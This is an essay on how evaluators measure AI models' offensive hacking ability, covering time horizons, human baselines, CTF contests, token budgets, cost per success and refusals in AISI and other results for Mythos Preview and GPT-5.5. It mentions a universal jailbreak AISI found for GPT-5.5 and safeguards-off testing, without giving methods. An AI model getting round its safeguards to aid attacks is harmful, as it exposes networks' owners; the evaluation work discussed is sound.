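Neither AISI's post on Mythos Preview nor its comparison of open-weight models explains how AISI arrived at its 20-hour estimate for The Last Ones, although the Mythos Preview post refers readers to a paper for more detail on the range. The method matters because different methods can give very different estimates. Adding up the times for the 32 steps would give 20 hours if they averaged 37.5 minutes each, but that total would leave out the time someone who doesn't know the route would spend on dead ends. An expert estimating the whole attack at once might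 include that time.

Timed attempts by skilled testers are much better evidence of a range's difficulty than the months that designers spent building it. According to Ghanem, building a range involves running several operating systems on virtual machines, separating parts of the network with firewalls, installing monitoring tools and placing clues that fit together across the network. This work would take just as long if the designers left "admin" as the administrator's password, and an attacker could then finish in minutes. The five months that AISI spent on Zero Energy may suggest that it took care, but the router mistake made the range easier without shortening the building work.

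### Time horizons

A time horizon condenses a model's results on many tasks into one length of time. The method comes from METR, a research non-profit that uses it mainly for software tasks. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* applied it to five hacking benchmarks in June 2025. The evaluator gives each task a human time, runs the model on all the tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's success to the human time. The 50% horizon is the time at which the curve passes through 50%. The curve has a logistic form, which can be written as:

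`chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)`

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% horizon, and b controls how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The chance of success is one half when t equals h, and 80% when (t / h)^b equals one quarter, so a model with a 50% horizon of two hours has an 80% horizon of 30 minutes if b is 1, and of one hour if b is 2. If a report gives a horizon without its success rate, readers could misjudge the model's horizon by a factor of two, four or more.

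AISI estimates that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes. The estimate is for AISI's own testing setup, with 2.5 million tokens per task, and AISI says it covers other tasks only "so long as they are similar to those in our narrow cyber suite". AISI had only two ranges at the time and left them out of the calculation, so the estimate doesn't cover attacks on whole networks. Completing The Last Ones, a single task with an estimated length of 20 hours, therefore doesn't show that a model has a 20-hour time horizon.

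The method stops working when a model hardly ever fails. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same on five of the six. To see why this is a problem, imagine a model that attempts six ten-hour tasks once each and solves them all, and assume that b is 1. The chance of that perfect score depends on the model's true 80% horizon:

- **12 hours:** 32%
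- **120 hours:** 88%
- **1,200 hours:** 99%

The perfect score is some evidence against a horizon of 12 hours, but it can hardly distinguish a horizon of 120 hours from one of 1,200. Only failures on longer tasks could do that. AISI's error bars for both models therefore extend far upwards. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens partly so that they still fail sometimes, and says that it could not calculate horizons without the limit. When a model reaches the maximum score on a test like this, the report should give a lower bound for the horizon and the length of the longest task.

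### Doubling times

Evaluators also use horizons to measure the speed of progress. AISI estimated in November 2025 that the cyber horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it put the doubling time at 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem step by step before answering) appeared. Leaving out any one model gives a figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI calculated a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, from METR's results on software tasks. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than AISI's trend predicted, and AISI said it was unclear whether they marked a new, faster trend.

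The drop from 8 months to 4.7 may not be entirely due to faster progress. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which gives the 8-month figure as an upper bound, tracked horizons from early 2023 and used expert estimates of task length. A later start date can by itself shorten the doubling time. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the safety research firm Lyptus Research found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024. AISI also reports that raising the token limit changes how fast the best models seem to improve. A doubling time should therefore be reported with its start date, its list of models and the token limit on each run.

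The horizons themselves differ even more between studies. All of these are for a 50% success rate:

| Study | Source of the human times | Horizon of the best models | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ***Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*** | Competition data | About 1 hour for a median participant, March 2025 | Not applicable |
| ***AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*** | Estimates only | 6 minutes, June 2025 | About 5 months |
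| **AISI, *Frontier AI Trends Report*** | Expert estimates | Over 1 hour, mid-2025 | About 8 months |
| **Lyptus Research** | Study with ten professionals | About 3 hours, models from February 2026 | 5.7 months since 2024 |

In mid-2025, then, the best models had a horizon of six minutes or more than an hour, depending on the study. The studies used different tasks. In *extending cyber task horizons*, Peters (2025) also lists single attempts among the limits of his June study, which produced the six-minute figure. A reader who compared the two horizons could easily infer a tenfold improvement or decline that never happened.

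### When the human times are wrong

Suppose every human completion time in a test is 1.5 times too long, so that a 20-minute task is listed as taking 30 minutes. The models still solve the same tasks, so the curve keeps its shape, but every time horizon is also 1.5 times too long. A factor of 1.5 is 0.585 of a doubling (the base-2 logarithm of 1.5). At 4.7 months per doubling, the error makes a model appear about 2.7 months more advanced than it is.

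The doubling time would still be right, because the error multiplies the horizons of old and new models by the same factor. Growth from 10 minutes to 40 is two doublings, and so is growth from 15 minutes to 60.

The estimated doubling time would be wrong if the error in task times differed between short and long tasks. Suppose the true horizon rises from 15 minutes to 8 hours in 23.5 months, which is five doublings of 4.7 months each. If the times for short tasks are correct but those for the longest are 1.5 times too long, the evaluator will record a rise from 15 minutes to 12 hours. That is about 5.6 doublings, so the estimated doubling time is 4.2 months. If the longest times are too short by the same factor, the estimate is 5.3 months.

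Random errors in task times make the link between length and success look weaker than it is, which flattens the fitted curve. This tends to lower the 80% horizon relative to the 50% horizon, even when the errors average out.

AISI is most exposed to errors that differ between short and long tasks, because it has timed few people on the long ones. An error of the size in the example would change its doubling time about as much as leaving out one model. AISI could still conclude that horizons double within months, but anyone who used the 4.7-month figure to predict when models will complete week-long attacks could be wrong by several months.

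## Which people were the models compared with?

The human time for a task depends on who attempts it, what help they have and how the evaluator counts failed attempts. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, evaluators should state how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how the evaluators recruited them. They should also describe what resources participants could use and how their test differed from the model's. Evaluators without a human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible.

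Reports of hacking tests need to give the same facts and a few more, but the disclosure can be short. In an invented example, a report might state that five security testers, each with at least five years' experience, worked separately on a cyber range. The evaluator found them through a security firm and checked their skills on a shorter range. None had seen the test range or its solution. They could use the internet and ordinary hacking tools, but no AI models. The evaluator paid them by the hour, with a bonus for finishing, and set a limit of 12 hours. Three finished, after 4, 6 and 8 hours, and two gave up at 12.

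Leaving out any of these details could mislead readers. Someone who has seen the solution may finish in minutes. A team of five that takes 4 hours may have done 20 hours of work. Hourly pay alone gives people little reason to hurry, while a bonus for speed may tempt them to abandon a difficult task. If the participants used an AI model, the baseline partly measures that model's ability.

### Counting the people who gave up

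In the invented example, the three people who succeeded took a mean of 6 hours. The median over all five is 8 hours, because the two who gave up would have needed more than 12 hours and so rank behind the other three. The five spent 42 hours in total, or 14 hours per success. A report could present 6, 8 or 14 hours as "expert time", and all three figures are correct.

A model that completes the range in 7 hours would be slower than the experts if the report uses the mean of their successful times, but faster if it uses the median. Switching from the mean to the median would also lengthen every time horizon by a third if every task in the test had the same pattern.

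Ignoring failed attempts makes a task look shorter than it is, because the people who would have taken longest are the most likely to give up. The median time over everyone who tried avoids this if at least half of them succeed; otherwise, the evaluator can give only a lower bound on the median. The simplest solution is to list every attempt with its time and outcome, so that readers can calculate whichever figure they need.

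### METR's baselines

METR has documented unusually well how long people took to complete its tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports that METR paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who had about five years of relevant experience on average. They made 558 attempts at tasks from two sets, HCAST and RE-Bench, and 286 of those attempts succeeded. METR's researchers estimated the times for another 21 tasks from similar tasks and looser trial runs.

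On HCAST, people worked in the same computer environment as the models. METR recorded their screens and voices to prevent cheating, paid bonuses for success and for beating other people's times, and excluded attempts that used forbidden AI tools. On RE-Bench, people could use AI tools. They had a fixed eight hours to score as highly as possible, so METR rated those tasks as eight hours long and used people's scores to decide what counted as a success.

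For the other tasks, METR uses the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary mean. In the invented example, the geometric mean would be about 5.8 hours. Kwa and colleagues left out failures partly because many had causes that don't apply to models. Some people lacked the expertise, and others may have been bored or interrupted. The pay scheme also encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early so they could move on to tasks where they expected to earn more.

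Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this makes tasks look shorter and models less capable than they are. They are less confident in the times for long tasks, where often fewer than half of the people succeeded. They also measured people the way they measure models, by finding the task length at which people succeed half the time, and got about 1.5 hours, even though METR paid people for up to eight hours per task. They think the pay scheme made this figure artificially low, but it shows how much the measured human performance depends on the way failures are treated.

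METR's count of failures is not entirely clear. The main text reports 286 successes in 558 attempts (51%) on HCAST and RE-Bench combined, but an appendix reports 286 successes in about 460 attempts (62%) on HCAST alone. RE-Bench may account for the difference, since nobody could finish its tasks early or fail them in the usual sense.

Familiarity with the work can matter more than general skill. METR gave outside contractors five real problems from one of its code projects and compared their times with those of the staff who maintained it. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. On one problem, a maintainer needed 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The models' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. In hacking, too, a tester who has worked on a company's network for years would probably find its weak points much sooner than a stranger. Strangers are the fairer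 comparison for an attack from outside, and insiders for an attack by an employee.

METR's staff also watched recordings of 50 attempts. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Human times on short tasks therefore depend partly on how clear the instructions were.

### Working time and elapsed time

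Suppose someone starts an online puzzle at six on Friday evening and gives up after 20 minutes. They try again at nine on Monday morning and solve it in 10 minutes. Their working time is half an hour, but the elapsed time is more than 63 hours. METR's recordings can show the working time, but a website that logs only answers can easily give the elapsed time instead.

*AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 70 CTF tasks in which the target is an AI system, such as a chatbot that guards a secret. The tasks come from Crucible, a free website run by the security company Dreadnode, and the human solving times come from Crucible's users. The paper reports that models finish in minutes what typically takes people hours or days, and are more than 5,000 times faster on hard tasks.

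The human times in *AIRTBench* are probably elapsed times that include breaks. They cannot be working time, because the five people who solved a task called brig1 took 2,439.9 hours on average, which is 61 weeks at 40 hours a week. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of the same website with several of the same authors, measured the time from a user's first submission to the successful one, including all breaks.

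The averages also differ enormously between the two studies:

| Task | Average in the earlier study (people who solved it) | Average in *AIRTBench* (people who solved it) |
|---|---|---|
| **pieceofcake** | 12.5 hours (87) | 0.5 hours (9) |
| **squeeze1** | 62.9 hours (94) | 2.8 hours (26) |
| **whatistheflag4** | 288.3 hours (97) | 11.5 hours (41) |
| **brig1** | 1,923.0 hours (14) | 2,439.9 hours (5) |

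On three of these tasks, the averages differ by a factor of more than 20. A few people who came back after weeks or months could cause such a gap, because one absence that long can outweigh dozens of quick solutions.

Medians are much less sensitive to long absences. Mulla and colleagues found that successful users spent a median of 22 minutes on a task. For whatistheflag4, they give an average of 321 hours for people who worked by hand and what is apparently a median of 3.9 minutes. In *AIRTBench*, the models that solved this task took between 1.6 and 19.9 minutes, so a typical successful person was about as fast as the models. The 3.9 minutes is somewhat too low because the clock started only at the first submission, but any earlier reading and thinking is unlikely to have taken days.

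The models may still be faster on many tasks, but the data do not support the claim that they are thousands of times faster. Dreadnode could estimate the difference more accurately from the logs it already has. Mulla and colleagues split each user's activity into sessions, starting a new one after any gap of more than five minutes. Adding up the sessions would underestimate working time, because it would miss work done away from the website, and the elapsed time would usually overestimate it.

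The comparison also leaves out failures on both sides. On a hard task called turtle, only 4 of 69 people succeeded. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in only one of its ten runs, and its time of 8.9 minutes covers that run alone. Dawson and colleagues describe the people as security researchers, but anyone could use the website. In the earlier study, 41% of users never solved a task.

### Contests between people and AI

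A contest avoids some of these problems because people and models attempt the same tasks at the same time. In 2025 Hack The Box and Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI capabilities, held a 48-hour contest with 20 challenges in cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). According to Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025), five of the eight AI teams solved 19 challenges. The best AI team came 20th out of 403, behind the 19 human teams that solved all 20.

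Palisade's *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* places the best AI team in the top 5% of all 403 registered teams. Only 158 of those teams solved anything, and the AI team was in the top 13% of that group. The other 245 may have tried and failed, or they may never have started, in which case ranking above them is not evidence of skill.

Even a very weak result can earn a high percentile when the ranking includes teams that solved nothing. In the Cyber Apocalypse competition, one of Palisade's own agents solved only 2 of the 62 challenges, which put it in the top 40% of registered teams but the bottom fifth of those that solved anything. Anthropic's *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025) reports that Claude often finished in the top 25% of competitors, though it lagged behind the best human teams on the hardest challenges. In Cyber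 Apocalypse, a team just inside the top 25% of registered teams would have been about average among teams that solved something. A report should give the rank along with the number of teams that registered, the number that attempted a challenge and the number that solved at least one.

A team's rank also depends on when it is recorded. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports that an agent called CAI came first among the AI teams, and sixth overall during the first three hours, after which its developers paused it. By the end, no AI team ranked higher than 20th. CAI's sixth place partly reflects its speed, while the final ranking reflects what the teams could solve in two days.

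The people at the top of these rankings are not typical security staff. Palisade was surprised that the best human teams were about as fast as the AI teams, and asked them how they had kept up. The human teams credited their long experience as professional CTF players, and one person said he played for internationally ranked teams. Many of the top human teams had five members, although a team of two came second. Matching such a team at puzzles is impressive, but it doesn't show how a model compares with one ordinary security tester at a company.

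The two organisers also count the AI teams differently. Hack The Box counts eight AI teams and 403 human teams. Palisade counts seven AI agents, four of which solved 19 challenges, and includes the AI teams in its total of 403. Two of the agents were Palisade's own. These differences hardly affect the main result, but a report should define what it counts as a team and disclose when an organiser also competes.

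A bigger contest in November 2025, NeuroGrid, had 36 challenges and lasted 72 hours. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that 958 of the 1,337 registered human teams attempted a challenge, as did 120 of the 156 registered AI teams. People oversaw the AI teams' work, so the contest compared people who used AI agents with people who didn't.

Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that teams with AI solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of human teams overall, but at 1.69 times the rate among the top 5%. The best human team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI team solved 32. The average advantage therefore depends heavily on weaker or less committed human teams. It may also reflect who chose to enter with AI, since people who can set up a hacking agent may be more skilled or more motivated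 than the average entrant. The organisers would have to assign teams to the two groups at random to separate the effect of the AI from that of the people.

People also leave during a contest. Hack The Box counted 504 registrants, 217 of them active, in a contest it ran with the security company HackerOne. Of the active players, 98.2% completed the introductory task but only 34.1% completed the final one. Some of the others probably couldn't solve it, and some may have run out of time or lost interest. An agent doesn't get bored, so it may outrank people who could have solved just as much if they had stayed. Counting how many players opened the final task and worked on it would help to separate those who couldn't solve it from those who ran out of time or interest.

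### Ten minutes against twelve hours

GPT-5.5 solved one of AISI's reverse-engineering tasks in 10 minutes and 22 seconds. According to Digital Today, AISI said a human expert could spend about 12 hours on it. That is about 70 times as long as the model took.

"Could spend" sounds more like an estimate than a measurement, and AISI has few human timings for tasks this long. If anyone did attempt the task, readers need to know how many people tried, whether any of them failed, and whether they had seen the task before. The Decoder reports that AISI built its advanced tasks with two security firms, Irregular and Crystal Peak Security. Someone who had worked on the design would have a large advantage.

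Even if AISI's figure of 12 hours for a human expert is far too high, GPT-5.5 was probably still faster than a person. In METR's comparison, people who knew the code were up to 18 times faster than those who didn't. If a well-prepared expert were 18 times faster than AISI's figure, they would still need 40 minutes, almost four times as long as the model. But it would then be wrong to say that GPT-5.5 can do 12 hours of expert work, because the task would take such an expert only 40 minutes.

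The model's time needs context too, because ten minutes might be its usual time or its fastest run, and it might have failed in other runs. AISI also warns that models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly, and they easily complete others that people find hard, so a time ratio from one task is a poor guide to the ratio on another. A report that gives such a ratio should state beside it how many people were timed, even if the number is one or none.

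## Which model was tested, and under what settings?

A product name may not identify exactly which system was tested. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, run with a setting that uses extra computing power in parallel. OpenAI also gave AISI and CAISI two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 before release, one representative of the launch version and one that refused fewer hacking requests, so a result reported for "GPT-5.5" could refer to either.

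A report needs to give the model checkpoint, the test dates, the reasoning setting (how much the model may reason before each action) and the safeguards that were on. It also needs to describe the scaffold, its tools and how it handled records too long for the model to read at once. It should list every limit on tokens, turns (a turn is one command and its output), time and cost.

All this fits in a small table. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* gives most of it for its tests in software, mathematics and medicine:

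| Setting | What the evaluators used |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | "xhigh" for Anthropic's models and "high" for OpenAI's, with up to 16,000 reasoning tokens per reply |
| Scaffold | One simple loop, built in AISI's open-source Inspect software |
| Tools | A command line and Python, for tasks that needed them |
| Long records | A summary replaced the older turns once the record passed 130,000 tokens |
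| Token budget | 5 to 30 million per run, depending on the benchmark |
| Answers allowed | Up to 999 per run, but the run ended if the model kept repeating itself |
| Time | 90 minutes for each reply |

Small changes to the settings listed in such a table can change the score a lot. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, retries added 25 percentage points when the scaffold showed models whether each answer was right, but only 9 points when it didn't. AISI also told models whether they had succeeded in its hacking tests. That seems realistic, because an intruder can usually tell whether a break-in worked.

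Many evaluators leave these facts out. The same paper examined 61 sources that described tests on its non-hacking benchmarks, including system cards and leaderboards. It found no token limit in 42 of them, no time limit in 47 and no number of runs per task in 34. Some of the gaps may be harmless, since an evaluator who mentions no time limit may not have set one, but readers can't tell whether a limit was absent or just unreported.

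### Two checkpoints of Mythos Preview

In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs and did not solve Cooling Tower, an industrial range. Those results came from the first checkpoint AISI tested. In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint it had since received solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, the first time any model had completed Cooling Tower. With only ten runs each, luck could explain some of the rise on The Last Ones.

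AISI disclosed that its May figures came from a different checkpoint than its April figures, so readers know not to treat them as a correction. But it did not say how the checkpoints differed or which one Anthropic's customers used, so a company with access to Mythos Preview couldn't tell which results applied to its model.

A new checkpoint can also distort a trend. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* used the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview but listed the model under its April release date. A chart of ability against release date would show the newer checkpoint's score at the earlier date, making progress look slightly too fast. The error here is a few weeks at most, but it could be much larger if a developer kept updating a product for a year under one name.

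### Three results for GPT-5.5

The reported result for GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones also changed, with no explanation. OpenAI's system card of 23 April reported 1 success in 10 runs. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, a summary of AISI's post, gives 2 in 10. AISI reported 3 in 10 in May, but the web version of OpenAI's card still had 1 in 10 at the end of that month. Slashdot quotes Ars Technica as giving 3 in 10 for GPT-5.5 and 2 in 10 for Mythos Preview. The Mythos Preview figure conflicts with the one AISI gave in April, and someone may have swapped the two numbers.

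OpenAI's card gives AISI's average success rates on expert-level CTF tasks as 66.7% for GPT-5.5 and 52.4% for the older GPT-5.4. Digital Watch gives 71.4% for GPT-5.5 but the same 52.4% for GPT-5.4. If AISI had changed the tasks or the scoring, the older model's score would probably have changed too, so a change in the GPT-5.5 runs is more likely. AISI may have tested a later checkpoint, replaced runs spoiled by a technical fault, or recounted the successes after reading the logs.

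A later checkpoint would mean that the model had improved, while a recount would mean that the earlier figure was wrong. All three figures support the claim that GPT-5.5 can complete the range at least sometimes. But with one success, GPT-5.5 looks weaker than the first Mythos Preview checkpoint, and with three it looks equal. A dated note on whether these were the same ten runs, on the same checkpoint, would have shown which explanation was right.

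### Success against budget

The token budget can affect a score as much as the checkpoint does. Evaluators can show its effect by plotting the cumulative share of runs that had succeeded against the number of tokens used. If the curve is still rising at the end, a larger budget would probably have produced a higher score.

AISI and Irregular drew such curves for models released up to November 2025, using some of their private hacking tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used a form of context compaction. Recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allowed. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models also improved with more tokens, but less than newer ones did.

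As on AISI's ranges, each doubling of the token budget brought roughly the same gain. AISI gives the example of a model that might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times between those two figures, so each doubling adds 5.4 percentage points. Gaining another 5.4 points would take 100 million tokens, and 5.4 more would take 200 million.

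AISI says there were enough runs to show the effect but too few to estimate the true success rates precisely. It could not separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's, and it notes that METR's work suggests the pattern may not hold for all software engineering. The post also doesn't explain how the two organisations chose their tasks. If they favoured tasks that seemed difficult but solvable, the share of late solutions would be higher than in a full test suite.

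*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* later looked at ten models on 71 of AISI's CTFs and classed all ten as still improving at 50 million tokens, but this classification requires very little improvement. The paper measures how fast the success rate rises between half the budget and the full budget, and calls growth weak only if it is below one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, or about 0.3 points between 25 and 50 million tokens. With five runs on each of 71 tasks, two additional successes in that range, out of 355 runs, are enough for a model to count as still improving. The classification shows that the models were still improving at least slightly, but it doesn't show that they would score much higher with more tokens.

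On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had stalled early in the attack. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had levelled off near the top, probably because many of its runs had already finished, but AISI had found the older checkpoint still improving at 100 million tokens. A token budget large enough for one checkpoint may therefore be too small for another.

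Extra attempts also add to the budget. According to OpenAI's card, GPT-5.5 solved 66.7% of AISI's expert tasks on an average attempt, but 90.5% when a task counted as solved if at least one of five attempts succeeded. Five attempts with 50 million tokens each can use up to 250 million tokens, and a report that gives the higher score should include that total.

### Failures under a small budget

In AISI's example, a model limited to 2 million tokens per run would fail five runs in a row 77% of the time, even though it would succeed in 30% of longer runs. Those five failures would be very weak evidence that the model can't solve the task.

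More runs don't make up for a token budget that is too small. If a task takes at least 12 million tokens, a thousand runs of 2 million tokens will all fail, and they will show only that the model can't solve the task with 2 million tokens. When AISI removed its limit of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at the one long task it had not solved reliably before.

Failures are more informative when evaluators report how each failed run ended. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* does this for its non-hacking tests. When models received feedback on their answers, about 39% of the failed runs on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, ran out of tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, only about 1% of the failed runs ran out, and the rest ended because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer. More tokens might have helped some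 of the failed TerminalBench runs succeed, but they probably would not have helped much when the model was repeating itself.

### Cost per success

An attacker who can keep trying may care more about the total cost than about the success rate. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* therefore recommends reporting the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) proposes a similar measure for language models in general.

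In one of Irregular's challenges, a leading model had to exploit a misused encryption scheme. It succeeded in 1.7% of runs, and the average run cost $3.81, so the cost per success was $224. Successful runs cost $2.87 on average, because they stopped as soon as the model reached its goal. A report that gave only the average cost of successful runs would understate the cost per success by a factor of 78.

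The $224 is an average, so an attacker might have to spend more. It covers about 59 runs, which have a 64% chance of including at least one success. A 95% chance would take about 175 runs and $670. The estimate may also be unreliable. The 1.7% success rate could come from one success in 60 runs, in which case a second success would have roughly halved the estimated cost.

Cost per success also depends on the budget for each run. In this invented example, a model attempts a hard task 100 times, tokens cost $1 per million, and each run stops when it succeeds. One run succeeds after 2 million tokens, nine after 8 million and 20 after 40 million. The other 70 never succeed.

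| Budget per run | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million tokens | 1 | $200 | $200 |
| 10 million tokens | 10 | $974 | $97 |
| 50 million tokens | 30 | $4,374 | $146 |
| 100 million tokens | 30 | $7,874 | $262 |

A very small budget wastes money on runs that stop just before they would have succeeded, and a very large one wastes it on runs that are not making progress. AISI and Irregular found the same fall and rise in cost on their difficult tasks, and AISI suggests using the lowest point on the cost curve to estimate a model's ability without overspending. In the example, that point is 10 million tokens. That budget would suit an attacker who wants the cheapest success, but an evaluator who stopped there would report a success rate of 10% for a model that can reach 30%.

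Cost per success can fall because runs become cheaper or because more of them succeed. According to OpenAI, Irregular found that GPT-5.5's cost per success on CyScenarioBench was 2.7 times lower than GPT-5.4's. The average success rate rose nearly threefold, from 9% to 26%, so most of the saving probably came from fewer failures. GPT-5.5 also solved seven of the 11 challenges, while GPT-5.4 solved five. An unsolved challenge has no cost per success, so a report should list the challenges included in the average.

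For unsolved tasks, Irregular recommends stating how much the evaluator spent before giving up, because a task still unsolved after $10,000 is very different from one abandoned after $2. It also suggests reporting token counts as well as dollar costs, because prices change and an attack that costs $500 today might cost $50 in a year.

The measure is much less useful when an attacker can't risk failing. A spy agency may get only one attempt before its target notices and fixes the vulnerability. In that case, a 1.7% success rate is low no matter how little each run costs.

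### Safeguards and refusals

A test with the safeguards off shows what the model itself can do, which matters if someone steals the model, gets around its protections or has approved access to a less restricted version. The test doesn't show what an ordinary customer could do with the product. AISI included this caution with its GPT-5.5 results, according to Digital Watch.

A report that says a model was tested with "safeguards off" should say which safeguards were off. Classifiers and monitoring run outside the model, so a developer can disable them without changing it. Refusal training shapes the model itself, so a developer that wants to reduce refusals may have to supply a separate checkpoint, as OpenAI did. The distinction matters partly because a checkpoint retrained to refuse less might also differ slightly in ability. OpenAI's card doesn't say which of its two checkpoints solved The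 Last Ones.

The public product may not be much safer than the unrestricted model, since safeguards can fail. AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a way of prompting the model that got it to produce prohibited content for every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version worked. Readers therefore had evidence of GPT-5.5's abilities, but no independent evidence of how well the final safeguards kept the public from using them.

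When some safeguards stay on, the model may refuse to attack in some runs. Suppose it refuses in 8 of 20 runs, succeeds in 6 and tries but fails in 6. The success rate is 30% for a user who accepts the refusals, and 50% among the runs in which the model tried. The 50% is usually closer to the model's ability, but it may be too high if the runs cover different tasks and the model tends to refuse the hardest ones.

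A report should give all three counts so that readers can calculate either rate. If it counts refusals as failures without saying so, a model that declines to attack will look like one that can't attack. A model can also refuse late in a run, for example when it finds payroll records after taking over two machines, so the report should say how far each refused run got.

CAISI handled refusals differently when its specialists probed GPT-5.5 by hand. According to OpenAI, they used the launch version and turned to the reduced-refusal version for help when the launch version refused. This is a sensible way to explore what the model can do, but because the findings come from the two versions used together, they can't give a success rate for either one or show what a customer with only the launch version could achieve.

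### A low budget or a high one?

AISI uses a low budget to estimate time horizons and a high one for its harder CTFs. It says the low budget makes results comparable over time, but acknowledges that it understates what the best models can do. A low budget also leaves more money for extra tasks and repeated runs, and shows what an attacker with little money could achieve.

A low token limit makes comparisons over time less fair, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. Suppose a higher limit would raise an old model's success rate from 20% to 25% and a new model's from 40% to 60%. The new model's lead would grow from 20 points to 35. An evaluator who used only the low limit would underestimate how fast models were improving.

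Evaluators can often get both results from the same runs by using a high budget and recording how many tokens each success took. The low-budget score then counts only the successes that fit within the lower limit. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* recommends comparing generations of models this way, at equal budgets over a wide range. The method works only if a model behaves the same under either limit. A model told that it has only 2.5 million tokens may work differently, so a report should disclose whether the model was told its budget.

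Equal token budgets can cost very different amounts because developers charge different prices. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, instead compare models at fixed cost levels on Cybench's hacking challenges and a set of defensive investigations. A fixed cost level is better for judging what an attacker could afford this year, while a fixed token budget is better for tracking progress over several years because falling prices don't affect it.

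The high budget is clearly better for a decision about releasing a model, because an evaluator who underestimates the model may approve weaker safeguards than the model needs. The extra testing is also fairly cheap. AISI's runs cost about $10 on average under the limit of 50 million tokens, so five runs on each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550. Cyber-range runs cost more, but GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, so 12 runs at that price would cost about $2,000.

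## When does one model's score really beat another's?

A model can outscore another without being better at hacking if it had easier conditions or got lucky in a few runs. A report should therefore say whether all the models had the same tasks, token budget, scaffold and elicitation, and how many runs each model had. It should also say why the evaluator chose the comparison models, and whether it reran the older ones or copied their scores from an earlier report.

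Scores copied from earlier tests can mislead because evaluators keep improving their software. If an evaluator upgrades the scaffold in March, then compares a model tested in April with one tested in January, part of the gap may come from the upgrade. Copying is often reasonable, since reruns cost money and developers withdraw old models, but the report should give the test date and settings for each copied score.

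AISI discloses a lot of this in the chart captions of its April post on Claude Mythos Preview. On the easier CTFs, it ran models up to Claude 4 Opus 10 times per task and models from GPT-5 onwards 5 times. On The Last Ones, three older models had 15 runs of up to 10 million tokens but only 5 of up to 100 million. The average for such a model can jump at 10 million tokens just because the group of runs changes there, and AISI marks that point with a dashed line. AISI doesn't specify in the captions which older results it reran. The shaded bands on the chart run from the worst run to the best, so they are not margins of error and tend to widen, rather than shrink, as an evaluator adds runs.

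### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on expert tasks

In its April post, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had an average success rate of 73% on expert CTFs. Its next post, on GPT-5.5, reported 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 71.4% for GPT-5.5. Digital Watch reported that GPT-5.5 was "ahead of" Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* also ranked GPT-5.5 higher, but added that the gap was within the margin of error.

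It is unclear why Mythos Preview's score fell, but the change was probably only a few runs. In OpenAI's system card, GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% of expert tasks at least once in five attempts and GPT-5.4 solved 71.4%, which correspond to 19 and 15 tasks out of 21. The average scores also fit 21 tasks with five attempts each, or 105 runs. If the April score came from the same number of runs, Mythos Preview went from 77 successes to 72. GPT-5.5, which scored 66.7% in OpenAI's card, went from 70 to 75.

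Those two changes of five runs reversed the ranking. GPT-5.5 was second on average success in OpenAI's card and first about a week later. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview probably doesn't explain its lower score, because that checkpoint did better on the ranges. AISI may have repeated some runs or recounted the successes, as it may have for GPT-5.5. Readers need to know which it did to judge whether 73% or 68.6% is the better estimate.

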